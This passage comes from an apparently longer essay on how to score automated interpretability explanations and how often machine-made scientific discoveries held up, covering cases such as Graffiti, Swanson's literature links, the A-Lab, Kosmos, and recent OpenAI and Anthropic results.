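Correlation gives the most weight to the largest activations. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on "Wednesday", 3 on each of two unrelated words, and 0 on the other seven words of a passage. Given a label that mentions only "Wednesday", the model predicts 10 on that word and 0 on the others. The correlation is 0.92, above the 0.8 that OpenAI counted as good, even though the label misses two of the three words that activate the neuron.

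Simulation also takes a lot of compute, because it needs a prediction for every token. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced two tests that take less. In detection, a language model reads the label and a set of passages, and predicts whether the feature is active in each passage. In fuzzing, some words in each passage are marked, and the model predicts whether they are the words that activate the feature. The label "recipes" might pass detection for a feature that responds to the word "tablespoon", but fuzzing should expose the mistake, since many words in a recipe don't activate the feature.

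Small changes to these tests can reverse what they reward. InterpAgent, the agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, uses its own version of fuzzing, which marks one or two random words in a passage that activates the feature. It then asks a language model whether, according to the label, those words are responsible for the activation, and the score is the share of "yes" answers. In a 20-word passage with one responsible word, a random mark hits that word 5% of the time, so an exact label scores about 5% if the model answers correctly. A vague label such as "informal French" fits nearly every word of a French passage, so it could score close to 100%.

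### When the feature is rare

Detection tests usually contain about as many passages that activate the feature as passages that don't, but most features are rare in ordinary text. Suppose a feature is active on 0.5% of texts, and its label correctly flags 90% of those texts but also wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The label would be right 90% of the time on a balanced test.

In 10,000 ordinary texts, the feature is active on 50, and the label catches 45 of them. It also flags 995 of the other 9,950. Of the 1,040 flagged texts, only 45 activate the feature, which is about 4%. The same label looks very different depending on how common the feature is:

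| Texts that activate the feature | Flagged texts that really activate it |
|---|---|
| 50% (balanced test) | 90% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 1% | 8% |
| 0.5% | 4% |
| 0.1% | 1% |

Reporting accuracy on ordinary text wouldn't solve this. The label is still right about 90% of the time there, but a label that fits no text at all would be right 99.5% of the time.

For half of the flagged texts to be correct, the label could wrongly flag no more than about 0.45% of inactive texts. InterpAgent's detection test is too small to establish a rate that low. It uses five active and five inactive passages, and a label that wrongly flags 10% of inactive texts would still get all five inactive passages right 59% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.45%, a researcher would need to test about 660 random inactive texts and find none wrongly flagged.

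The balanced test can also be too harsh. InterpAgent picks inactive passages that resemble the active ones, such as other French text for a feature about informal French. A label may produce many errors on these passages but very few on ordinary text, so a useful report gives both error rates. Someone who wants to use a feature as an alarm for dangerous requests mostly needs the rate on ordinary text.

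### Seven measures at once

InterpAgent combines detection and fuzzing with five other measures and ranks labels by their average position on all seven. This should make it harder for a bad label to win because of a flaw in one measure, but several of the measures have related weaknesses.

Detection is scored with F1, the harmonic mean of the share of flagged passages that are active and the share of active passages that are flagged. If five of ten passages are active and a label is so vague that the model flags all ten, these shares are 50% and 100%, and F1 is 0.67. For another measure, a language model rates how well the label captures up to ten of the passages that activate the feature most. A label that wrongly covers other passages can still do well on this measure, because the rating uses no inactive passages.

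Two more measures compare the feature's activations on two groups of texts to test whether the difference is large and unlikely to be due to chance. In the main text, the groups are texts on which the label predicts the feature will be active or inactive, which is a fair test. In the appendix, they are texts on which the feature actually was active or inactive. If the agent sorted the texts by their actual activations, the groups would differ for any label, and both measures would have the same flaw as Schmidt and Lipson's published score.

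InterpAgent uses the same measures to guide its rewriting and to judge whether a new label is better. Even so, the rewritten labels show little sign of progress. If all five candidate labels for a feature were equally good, each would win 20% of the time.

| Share of wins | Original | 1st rewrite | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet, layer 17 | 17% | 17% | 22% | 22% | 23% |
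| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 17 | 21% | 25% | 18% | 18% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, layer 13 | 21% | 27% | 18% | 21% | 13% |
| GPT-4o mini, layer 13 | 39% | 9% | 18% | 16% | 18% |

Claude's figures rise slightly, but they cover only 60 features. With GPT-4o mini, the original label won far more often than any single rewrite. A better check would rewrite labels using some of the measures, then compare the labels on the other measures with fresh texts.

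### Swapping attention heads

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* proposes a score that needs neither labels nor published answers. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should make little difference to the model's output. Haklay and colleagues exchange two sets of weights separately: those that determine where a head attends (KQ) and those that determine what it passes on (OV). For heads *h*₁ and *h*₂, the distance is:

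distance(*h*₁, *h*₂) = ½ × (√JSD after swapping KQ + √JSD after swapping OV)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much the next-token probabilities have changed. It is 0 if the two predictions are the same and, with base-2 logarithms, 1 if they have no token in common. Suppose the model gives "Mary" 90% and "John" 10%, and swapping KQ makes them equally likely. JSD is then about 0.15, and its square root is about 0.38. If swapping OV changes nothing, the distance between the heads is 0.19.

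The team measured this for every pair of heads in a circuit, using 40 prompts per task, and then scored the groups into which people or agents had sorted the heads. For each head, let *a* be its average distance to the others in its group and *b* its average distance to the heads of the nearest other group. The head's silhouette score is

(*b* − *a*) / (the larger of *a* and *b*)

which is close to 1 if the head clearly belongs in its group and negative if it is closer to another one. The score for a whole grouping is the average over its heads.

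| Circuit | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object (GPT-2 Small) | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Indirect object (Pythia-160M) | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

An average near zero sounds like failure, but random groups score well below zero. That is because *b* uses whichever other group happens to be nearest, so with several random groups it tends to be smaller than *a*. The agent's groups therefore contain some real structure in every circuit. The experts' groups beat its average everywhere, though only barely on coloured objects. (The one-shot system did about as well as the agent.)

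On four of the five circuits, groupings with better silhouette scores also tended to match the experts' groups more closely. On Pythia there was almost no relationship. Haklay and colleagues suggest using the score to choose among several runs, which is reasonable where the relationship holds, but the best run's score is then a poor guide to how good a typical run is.

Using more prompts wouldn't remove the measure's other limits. It covers only attention heads, and the score doesn't depend on the groups' descriptions, so an agent that sorted every head correctly could score well even if every description was wrong. Two heads that hardly affect the output will seem interchangeable even if they do different things. Heads with the same job in different layers may read the information in different forms, so swapping their weights could still disrupt the model. The team calls the method a proof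 of concept.

### Language models as judges

Most scores for English explanations depend on a language model, either to apply the explanation or to compare it with a correct answer. There is good evidence that language models acting as judges agree with people about general chat answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another.

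A model judge's agreement with people about chat answers is weaker support for using it to judge interpretability. A person who reads two chat answers can often tell which is more helpful, but nobody can tell from a label alone whether it describes what a neuron does. If a person and a model both prefer "days of the week" because it sounds like a sensible concept, their agreement is not evidence that the label fits the neuron. Agreement with people is useful evidence only if those people have checked the explanation against the network.

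Models can also favour their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that models scored their own summaries higher than others that people considered equally good. The better a model could recognise its own text, the stronger this preference was. The models in both studies are now old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones, but the risk is clear when the same model writes and judges the explanations.

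HYVE's developers reduced this risk by counting the lower of two models' scores. Haklay and colleagues avoided it by having GPT-5 judge Claude's explanations. But GPT-5 had memorized much of the indirect-object circuit, so it may have filled in details that a vague explanation left out.

Even with a perfect judge, the way a researcher averages its verdicts can reward an agent for how it groups components. One of Haklay and colleagues' measures calculates accuracy within each of the agent's groups, then averages those accuracies without weighting them by group size. Suppose an agent is right about five components and wrong about five. If it gives each correct component its own group and puts the other five together, it scores 5/6, or 83%, although only half its answers are right. The team's separate measure of whether the groups match the experts' would reveal this, so readers should check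 both.

### Scoring answers that are known to be wrong

Hillar and Sommer also tested the published score on Schmidt and Lipson's own recording of a mass on springs. When they varied the coefficients of a formula for the system's energy, the plot of the score was flat. Their own score, which uses Hamilton's equations directly, had a clear peak at the right coefficients.

The same check works for any explanation score, and a researcher can run it without knowing the right answer. They can score a label taken from another feature, the label "any text", and the agent's label with one detail changed. Labels for a network with random weights are another useful comparison. If a language model is the judge, a different model can first reword all the labels so that the judge can't recognise its own style.

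Changing one detail of an explanation and scoring it again is often the most informative check. Suppose an agent reports that a neuron detects bow ties, and this explanation scores 0.9. If "neckties" also scores 0.9, the score supports only the claim that the neuron responds to something worn around the neck.

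## How often machine-made discoveries held up

A system's confirmation rate is the share of all its claims that independent checks confirmed. Calculating it requires knowing how many claims the system made, how many were checked and how many passed, and for most systems at least one of these numbers is missing. A system can also make mostly true claims of which few are new, and even the new ones may not be important.

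Kramer and colleagues credit BACON with rediscovering more than a dozen established laws, all true but none new. AM likewise rediscovered prime numbers. In *Automating the Practice of Science* (2024), Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues write that most programs for finding laws and models still only rediscover existing knowledge. They list a few possible exceptions, such as scaling laws in plasma physics and new models of how people make decisions. Each system below was claimed to have found something new.

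### Rules for steroids

Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules for how molecules break apart in a mass spectrometer, has a short record. Its developers first tried it on amines and estrogenic steroids, two classes whose rules chemists had already published, and it rediscovered known rules. It then produced rules for three related families of steroids, the mono-, di- and triketoandrostanes, for which nobody had reported any. The team published the new rules in the *Journal of the American Chemical Society* in 1976.

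The rediscoveries served as a positive control. The new rules also had to fit measured spectra and satisfy the mass spectrometry experts on the team. It is unknown how many of the new rules held for compounds that chemists measured later.

Langley writes that by 2000, many discoveries made with the help of computers had appeared in refereed journals. This is good evidence that such programs can produce publishable science, but it doesn't show how often their discoveries were confirmed, because a list of publications leaves out the failures.

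### Graffiti's conjectures

Graffiti made far more claims and left the checking to other people. Siemion Fajtlowicz began writing it at the University of Houston in the mid-1980s. It worked on graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. The program stored a collection of graphs with many measurements of each one, and proposed that some measurement is never larger than another, or than some combination of others. Later versions kept a conjecture only if:

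- it was true of every stored graph;
- for at least one stored graph, it set a tighter limit than all the conjectures already on the list.

One of Graffiti's best-known conjectures is that the average distance between points in a connected graph is never more than its independence number, the size of the largest set of points with no two joined. The table shows whether this holds for three small graphs. It also includes a simple rival conjecture, invented for this example, that the average distance is never more than half the number of points.

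| Graph with four points | Average distance | Independence number | Half the number of points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair joined | 1.00 | 1 | 2 |
| A chain | 1.67 | 2 | 2 |
| A centre joined to the other three | 1.50 | 3 | 2 |

Both conjectures are true of all three graphs. If Graffiti already had the one about the independence number, it would still keep the other, because that one sets a tighter limit on the last graph (2 instead of 3). The rule removes many uninteresting statements, but it doesn't test whether a conjecture is true of graphs outside the collection.

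Mathematicians had to settle whether the conjectures were true. Fan Chung proved the one about the independence number in 1988. Another conjecture was about the number of colours needed to colour a graph so that no two joined points have the same colour. It said that this number is never more than the rank of the graph's adjacency matrix, which is the number of independent rows in the table showing which points are joined. Cyriel van Nuffelen had already proposed this in 1976, and Noga Alon and Paul Seymour refuted it in 1989 with a graph that needs 32 colours but has rank 29. The conjecture was still important, because the question of how far the number of colours can exceed the rank is closely tied to a central problem about how much two computers must communicate to solve a task together.

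Fajtlowicz circulated hundreds of conjectures, and many mathematicians, including Paul Erdős, worked on them. Some became theorems, many were false and others stayed open. The total in each group is unknown, and any older count is probably out of date, because AI systems have recently settled open problems in combinatorics, the field that includes graph theory.

### Links between papers that nobody had read together

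Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, looked for discoveries whose parts were already published in separate papers that no one had connected. In 1986 he noticed that papers on Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the blood vessels of the fingers close up, reported thick blood and sticky platelets. A separate group of papers reported that fish oil makes blood thinner and platelets less sticky. The two groups rarely cited each other. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

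In 1989, Ralph DiGiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah published a controlled trial of fish oil in 32 patients with Raynaud's. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which has no underlying disease, 5 of the 11 who took fish oil no longer had an attack when the researchers exposed them to cold, compared with 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's was due to another disease didn't improve. The trial therefore supported the hypothesis only for primary Raynaud's, and with very few patients.

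In 1988 Swanson listed eleven indirect links between migraine and magnesium deficiency. Two German trials tested magnesium as a preventive treatment in 1996 and disagreed:

- Peikert and colleagues gave it to half of 81 patients. Attacks became 42% less frequent with magnesium and 16% less frequent with a placebo.
- Pfaffenrath and colleagues studied 69 patients. Magnesium worked for 10 of 35, and the placebo for 10 of 34.

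The doses and compounds differed, which may explain the conflict. In 2012, US guidelines for neurologists rated magnesium as probably effective. The magnesium idea is less clearly new than the fish oil one, because at least one magnesium researcher had suggested using it against migraine before 1988.

How much of the work behind these discoveries was done by a machine is also debatable. Swanson found the fish oil link by searching databases and reading, and only later developed software, called Arrowsmith, to help with such searches. His method was systematic enough for a program to follow, but he himself judged which links made medical sense.

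### Forty-one new materials

The A-Lab at Berkeley is a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic powders. In November 2023, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) reported that the lab had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted (71%) in 17 days.

The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of materials whose properties researchers have calculated. For each target the A-Lab followed these steps:

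1. Choose ingredients and a temperature, using models trained on published recipes.
2. Mix the powders and heat them.
3. Shine X-rays on the product and record the angles at which they come out most strongly. These peaks depend on how the atoms are arranged.
4. Have software estimate from the peaks how much of the product is the target.
5. If it is half or less, try another recipe.

Chemistry World reports that Robert Palgrave, a materials chemist at University College London, raised serious problems with the X-ray analysis soon after publication. Leslie Schoop of Princeton then offered to work with him on a full critique. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, conceded that "a human can perform a higher-quality [XRD] refinement on these samples", as VentureBeat reported. (XRD is X-ray diffraction, and refinement means fitting a model of the atoms to the peaks.)

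Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, the critique that resulted, went through all 43 products, including two that needed human help. The A-Lab had classified 36 as full successes and 7 as partial ones. Leeman and colleagues found at least one problem with 35 of the 36:

| Problem | Number of the 36 |
|---|---|
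| No evidence that the atoms were ordered as predicted, when a disordered version was already known | 24 |
| The model fitted the X-ray data very badly | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit wasn't the one predicted | 8 |
| The compound was correctly identified but already reported | 3 |

The most common problem is easiest to see in magnesium nickel oxide (Mg₃NiO₄), one of the two products that needed human help. The Materials Project predicted a crystal in which magnesium and nickel occupy separate, regularly repeating positions. Chemists already knew a material in which the two metals share positions at random, in any proportion. The ordered crystal should produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21 degrees, but the A-Lab's sample didn't have one.

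The spacing of the atoms also suggests that the sample was a random mixture. In such a mixture, the width of the crystal's repeating unit changes steadily from 4.214 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre) for pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 for pure nickel oxide. The sample measured 4.203, about 26% of the way between the two. A random mixture with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom should be 25% of the way. The A-Lab had almost certainly made a material that chemists had studied for years.

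Five other products were closely related to Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used. Leeman and colleagues concluded that none of the A-Lab's products was new.

They attribute many of these mistakes to looking only for confirmation. The A-Lab checked whether the target material could explain the diffraction peaks, but a claim of novelty also requires showing that known materials can't. An interpretability agent that tests only whether its own label fits a neuron likewise fails to rule out other explanations.

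### What the correction changed

*Nature* published a correction in January 2026, more than two years after the original article. In their *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues write that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the training data, which left 40 reported successes. They then reanalysed the X-ray data by hand, confirmed 36 and found 4 inconclusive. Referees reviewed this work. The corrected article, retitled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, gives a success rate of 36 out of 57, or 63%.

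Leeman and colleagues also discussed 36 compounds, but not the same 36. They left out partial successes and included two compounds that needed human help.

The correction and the critique conflict less than they seem to because they mostly address different questions. The corrected article counts a synthesis as successful if it produces the target or a partly disordered version of it. By that standard, a random mixture of magnesium and nickel can count as a success, so the critics' most common objection no longer applies. Of the reported successes, 90% hold up as compounds the A-Lab made, but according to the critics, none were new.

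Researchers still disagree about the data. Leeman and colleagues called half of the fits very poor, while Szymanski and colleagues say that the peaks of all 36 confirmed products can be explained satisfactorily only if the target is present. The critics had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs and didn't claim that their own fits were definitive. The A-Lab's team had the original data but was checking its own work. The figure of 36 is therefore reasonable but not settled, while the claim of 41 new materials can no longer be defended.

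### Kosmos and its interpretations

Edison Scientific's Kosmos takes a dataset and a research goal and works for up to 12 hours. It runs many agents that analyse the data or read papers, stores their results in a shared record and ends by writing a few reports. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) took 102 statements from three of these reports and asked expert scientists to classify each as supported or refuted. The experts didn't see the code or papers behind a statement, so they had to redo the analysis or search the literature themselves.

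Mitchener and colleagues report percentages, and only one set of whole numbers fits them all:

| Type of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Claim from the literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation that combines the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Interpretation was the weakest and most interesting part of Kosmos's output, which was 79.4% accurate overall. "This substance rose by 40%" is a data analysis result that another analyst can reproduce, while "It rose because the cell was saving energy" is an interpretation. Kosmos got 11 of 19 interpretations right. With so few, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. But if the two types of statement were equally reliable, a gap this large between them would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

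A report also depends on many statements. If each had a 79.4% chance of being right, independently of the others, a report with ten statements would have only a 10% chance of being entirely right. Errors probably cluster, so that chance may be higher, but 79.4% still isn't a reliable estimate of the chance that a report's main conclusion is true.

Mitchener and colleagues also describe seven discoveries in detail. Three reproduce findings that people had already made but Kosmos hadn't read during its runs. In one, Kosmos analysed data from the brains of mice that researchers had cooled to protect them from injury. It concluded, as the researchers had, that the brains were recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, instead of making new ones. Its estimates for the 15 substances that changed most matched the researchers' almost perfectly.

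That match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Kosmos had the same dataset as the researchers and agreement shows only that both analysed it in similar ways. The data recorded how much of each substance was present at one moment, not how fast the brain was making it. Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that Kosmos therefore couldn't rule out new production. Reanalysing the same data could only catch mistakes in the calculation, whereas a new experiment could have contradicted both the researchers and Kosmos.

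The other four discoveries are supposed to be new. Experts checked each with their own analysis, and the research groups that worked with Kosmos rated its findings as moderately to completely novel. These expert opinions are useful, but they come from collaborators, and other laboratories have not had enough time to build on the results.

### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematicians can check results more strictly with Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic and earlier results. In November 2026, OpenAI published a Lean-verified disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture.

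The conjecture is about polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides in any number of dimensions. In the 1950s, Warren Hirsch asked whether the distance between two corners, counted in edges along the shortest path, is always at most the number of sides minus the number of dimensions. A cube has six sides and three dimensions, and no two of its corners are more than 6 − 3 = 3 edges apart. Francisco Santos found a counterexample in 2010, but it exceeded the limit by only 5%. That left the polynomial version, which says that the distance is at most some fixed polynomial in the number of sides and the number of dimensions. OpenAI's model proved that this version is also false.

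Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that she believes the result because of the Lean certificate, although she hasn't looked at the proof. Her trust is reasonable, because a specialist who read a 57-page proof could miss an error that Lean would catch.

Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) makes this point about another of OpenAI's results. If someone had defined the distance between corners wrongly, Lean could accept a valid proof about the wrong quantity. A person still has to read the definitions and the final statement, though these are usually far shorter than the proof.

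Lean also doesn't assess novelty or importance, but there is good evidence of both here. Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, recalls running an open online collaboration to settle this conjecture in 2010, and another in 2015 and 2016 on the sunflower conjecture, a problem about families of sets. Neither group succeeded. OpenAI released solutions to both problems on the same day.

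A result that is important in theory may not be important in practice. The conjecture mattered partly because the simplex method, a standard way to solve planning problems, traditionally moves from corner to corner of a polytope. Huiberts explains that real software uses tricks that this description omits. She adds that, according to an AI model she asked, the smallest polytope in the construction has 10 to the power of 10¹⁹ dimensions.

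Only some of OpenAI's results have a Lean proof. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 103 groups of results in theoretical computer science, combinatorics and related fields, with 188 papers, as of October 7. It marks the groups that have Lean proofs and quotes OpenAI's warning that some of the others "could have issues". The same model wrote all of them, so readers should trust the marked groups more because of the Lean proofs, not because of the model's ability.

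### Random numbers and an unexplained enzyme

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had solved a historical puzzle in cryptography. A widely used US standard from 2000 includes a set of elliptic curves, the mathematical objects behind many digital signatures. Each curve was determined by a starting number, or seed, which the National Security Agency supplied without explanation. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) recounts the best earlier story, that an NSA employee had made the seeds from a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise".

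People who believed this story searched for the right phrase, and no phrase could have worked. Claude found that the seeds came from a standard random number generator that someone had started with the time of day:

1. Give the generator the current time in seconds.
2. Take the next 20 bytes it produces as a possible seed.
3. Build the curve, and reject the seed if the curve fails certain tests.
4. Continue with the next 20 bytes.

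Valsorda (2026) checked the claim by writing his own version of the procedure, as he describes in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*. He had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, so the question was open and at least some experts cared about it.

A coincidence is practically impossible. The two years concerned, 1997 and 1998, contain about 63 million seconds. If the generator could produce 1,000 seeds from each second, there would be about 63 billion possible seeds. But 20 bytes can take about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ values, so the chance that a particular seed would match one of those 63 billion by luck is about 4 in 10³⁸.

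Claude's account of where the numbers came from is correct, but nobody can yet say exactly how the NSA chose among the valid seeds. Valsorda says the procedure gives roughly twice as many as the standards contain, and he found no good explanation for why the others were left out.

Anthropic's other recent discovery claim is harder to assess. In September the company reported that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. CNN reported in October that the system's function was still unknown (*Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with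 Claude.

Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told *The New York Times* that Claude doesn't learn from users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them.

If Mestre is right, the finding is less novel but slightly more likely to be true, because two groups would have picked out the same system. Their agreement wouldn't show what the system does. Somebody would have to test the enzymes in a test tube or a cell to find that out. Until then, the evidence supports only the claim that the databases contain a set of genes that looks like CRISPR.

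### Comparing the checks

The table arranges the cases by how people checked them. It includes the robot scientist Adam.

| Kind of check | Case | What survived | What failed or is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof by people | Graffiti | Some conjectures, including the one Chung proved | Many refuted; totals unknown |
| Proof checked by Lean | OpenAI's mathematics | The Hirsch disproof and other formalised results | Errors among the rest; failed attempts |
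| Cheap repetition | Claude on the curve seeds | The origin of the seeds | One rule for choosing them |
| Cheap repetition | Kosmos, data analysis | 47 of 55 statements | 8 refuted |
| Laboratory test | Adam | 3 of 3 hypotheses that people checked by hand | 10 of the 12 new conclusions had no such check |
| Clinical trial | Swanson | Fish oil for primary Raynaud's | Fish oil for other Raynaud's; magnesium trials conflict |
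| Experts reading laboratory data | A-Lab | 36 of 40 compounds made | Novelty |
| Expert judgment | Meta-DENDRAL | Rules good enough to publish | Later record |
| Expert judgment | Kosmos, interpretation | 11 of 19 statements | 8 refuted |
| No test of function reported | Claude on the enzyme system | A resemblance to CRISPR | Function; novelty disputed |

A system's age is a poor guide to whether its discoveries will hold up. Chung's 1988 proof of a Graffiti conjecture is still secure, whereas the A-Lab's claim of novelty was challenged within weeks, although its software was decades newer. More powerful systems can make discoveries that older ones couldn't. Graffiti could only propose conjectures for people to prove, while OpenAI's model found its own proofs of much harder statements. But the claims of powerful systems aren't always reliable. Experts rejected two fifths of Kosmos's interpretations,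 even though it was far more capable than Meta-DENDRAL.

Comparisons within one system are the most useful because they hold age and power fixed. Kosmos did much better on statements an analyst could recompute than on interpretations. One claim about the A-Lab's powders held up well and another held up badly. So the kind of check a new claim has passed is a better guide to its reliability than the age or power of the system that made it.

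This conclusion has two weaknesses. It rests on only about ten cases, which were included because they are well known. The kind of check also depends on the kind of claim. A statement about polytopes is precise enough to prove, unlike one about why cooling protects the brain. Perhaps Kosmos's interpretations failed more often because they were harder claims, rather than because of how the experts checked them. We can't tell which from these cases, but the practical advice is the same, because a vague claim is harder to check and easier to get wrong.

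A strict check also doesn't raise a system's confirmation rate. Mathematicians refuted many of Graffiti's conjectures because a single counterexample is enough to disprove one. A looser check would have given Graffiti a higher confirmation rate but less reliable results. The A-Lab's 90% and Kosmos's 79% are therefore not comparable and don't show which system is better.

Whether the strict check comes before or after the announcement matters more. Fajtlowicz presented Graffiti's output as conjectures, so a refutation was a normal result. OpenAI ran the Hirsch disproof through Lean before publishing it. The A-Lab's team announced new materials based on its own automated analysis, and outsiders did the strict checking afterwards.

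### Claims that nobody counted

Every figure in the table could be too favourable, because people report successes more readily than failures. For example, Swanson's fish oil and magnesium links are famous because trials gave them some support. Developers have often tested later programs by checking whether they find the same two links, but a program can pass that test and still produce mostly useless suggestions.

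A large list of predictions is hard to judge from the few that have been confirmed. On the day the A-Lab's article appeared, Google DeepMind announced GNoME, which had predicted 2.2 million crystals and judged about 380,000 of them stable. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of these, or about 0.2%. Those matches show that GNoME can identify real materials, but they are weak evidence about the other 99.8%, because chemists chose what to make for their own reasons and probably favoured compounds that were easy to make or resembled known ones. In a small part of GNoME's list, Leeman and colleagues noticed the same confusion between ordered and disordered materials.

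A random sample would be much more informative. If researchers picked 100 of the 380,000 predicted materials at random and managed to make 80, they could conclude that the success rate for the whole list was probably between 71% and 87%.

Selective reporting weakens claims about a system's reliability more than claims that a particular proof is correct. Faisal (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how much computing the disproof took, what it asked the model to do or how much people steered the model. The disproof would still be correct if the model had failed on a thousand other problems. But unless such failures are reported, nobody can estimate how likely the model is to solve the next problem.

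With statistical findings, unreported failures also make the reported successes less likely to be true. This could happen with *AutoDiscovery*, a system that chooses its own hypotheses. In *AUTODISCOVERY*, Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025) let the system test 500 hypotheses on each dataset and rewarded it for surprising results. They measured surprise by asking its language model several times whether a hypothesis was true, both before and after giving it the result.

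Suppose the model answers "true" 3 times out of 10 before it is shown the result and 9 times out of 10 afterwards. The method starts with one imaginary "true" and one imaginary "false", to avoid extreme estimates from few answers. The model's belief beforehand is (1 + 3)/(2 + 10), or 33%. Afterwards the method pools all 20 answers, which gives (1 + 3 + 9)/(2 + 20), or 59%. The belief has crossed 50%, so the result counts as a surprise.

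Human experts found 67% of the system's surprising results surprising too. That is encouraging if the aim is to find results worth a scientist's time, though Agarwal and colleagues point out that scientists often disagree about what is interesting. Surprise isn't evidence of truth, however, and a search for surprises can collect errors. Here is how that might work, with invented numbers:

| | True hypotheses | False hypotheses |
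|---|---|---|
| Tested | 100 | 400 |
| Supported by the data | 80 | 20 |
| Supported and surprising | 10 | 15 |

The test here is good. It detects 80% of the true hypotheses and wrongly supports only 5% of the false ones, so 80 of the 100 supported hypotheses are true. But the model had already rated most of those 80 as likely, so few of them count as surprising, while the false ones often contradict its earlier ratings. The 25 surprising results are the ones that would go into a report, and 15 of them are wrong.

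Repeating the test on new data would remove most of the false results. About 8 of the 10 true results would pass again, but on average fewer than one of the 15 false ones would. The share of false results would fall from 60% to about 9%. This works only if the false results were due to chance. If they came from a bug in the program's code, the same code would probably produce them again on the new data, so somebody else should write the second test.

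## How often explanations of neural networks held up

Explanations of neural networks have had fewer outside checks than the discoveries in other sciences. The best-known reversals concern claims that people made by hand, before interpretability agents existed.

### Two human claims that later tests weakened

Researchers used to label a neuron by reading the sentences that activated it most and naming what they had in common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues at Google applied this method to BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, and examined the same neurons using sentences from several sources. A neuron often seemed to respond to one clear concept in sentences from one source and to a different, equally clear concept in sentences from another.

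They gave two reasons. First, any one collection covers only a narrow range of English. Second, sentences close together in BERT's internal space tend to be similar, so the top ten from one collection will often share a theme whatever the neuron does. Each label fit its own list of sentences but described the neuron poorly.

Agents often still start from the inputs that activate a unit most strongly in a single dataset, as MAIA does, so the illusion can recur with SAE features. Bolukbasi's remedy was to test a label on several datasets, which still takes little effort.

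The other claim is about where language models store facts. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used causal tracing, the form of patching that restores one layer at a time, to trace facts to the middle MLP layers of GPT models. They then changed the models' answers by editing those layers, which looked like good evidence that the facts were stored there.

If tracing shows where a fact is stored, edits should work best in the layers it points to. Peter Hase and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) and found almost no such relationship in the model GPT-J. Some layers were much better to edit than others, but once they knew which layer had been edited, the tracing result barely improved their predictions of success.

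Hase and colleagues undermined the use of successful edits as evidence of where a model stores a fact, but their result doesn't prove that causal tracing is wrong about the location. An edit can override a fact anywhere on its way to the output, so it may succeed in a layer that doesn't normally store the fact.

Later work has explained part of the mismatch. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that changing a direction in a network's activity can alter the answer by switching on a pathway the network doesn't normally use, and they linked this to fact editing. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) had more success with localization by choosing where to edit based on how a model looks facts up, rather than on which parts most affected its output. Their edits were harder to reverse and held up better when they rephrased the question. So finding the right place can help with editing, but causal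 tracing alone is a poor way to find it.

Neither case shows how often human explanations fail. People remember these cases because they were surprising, and nobody has retested a random sample of published claims. Smaller errors also go unnoticed for years, such as the label "previous-token head" on an attention head that usually attends to some other token.

### Plausible findings in random networks

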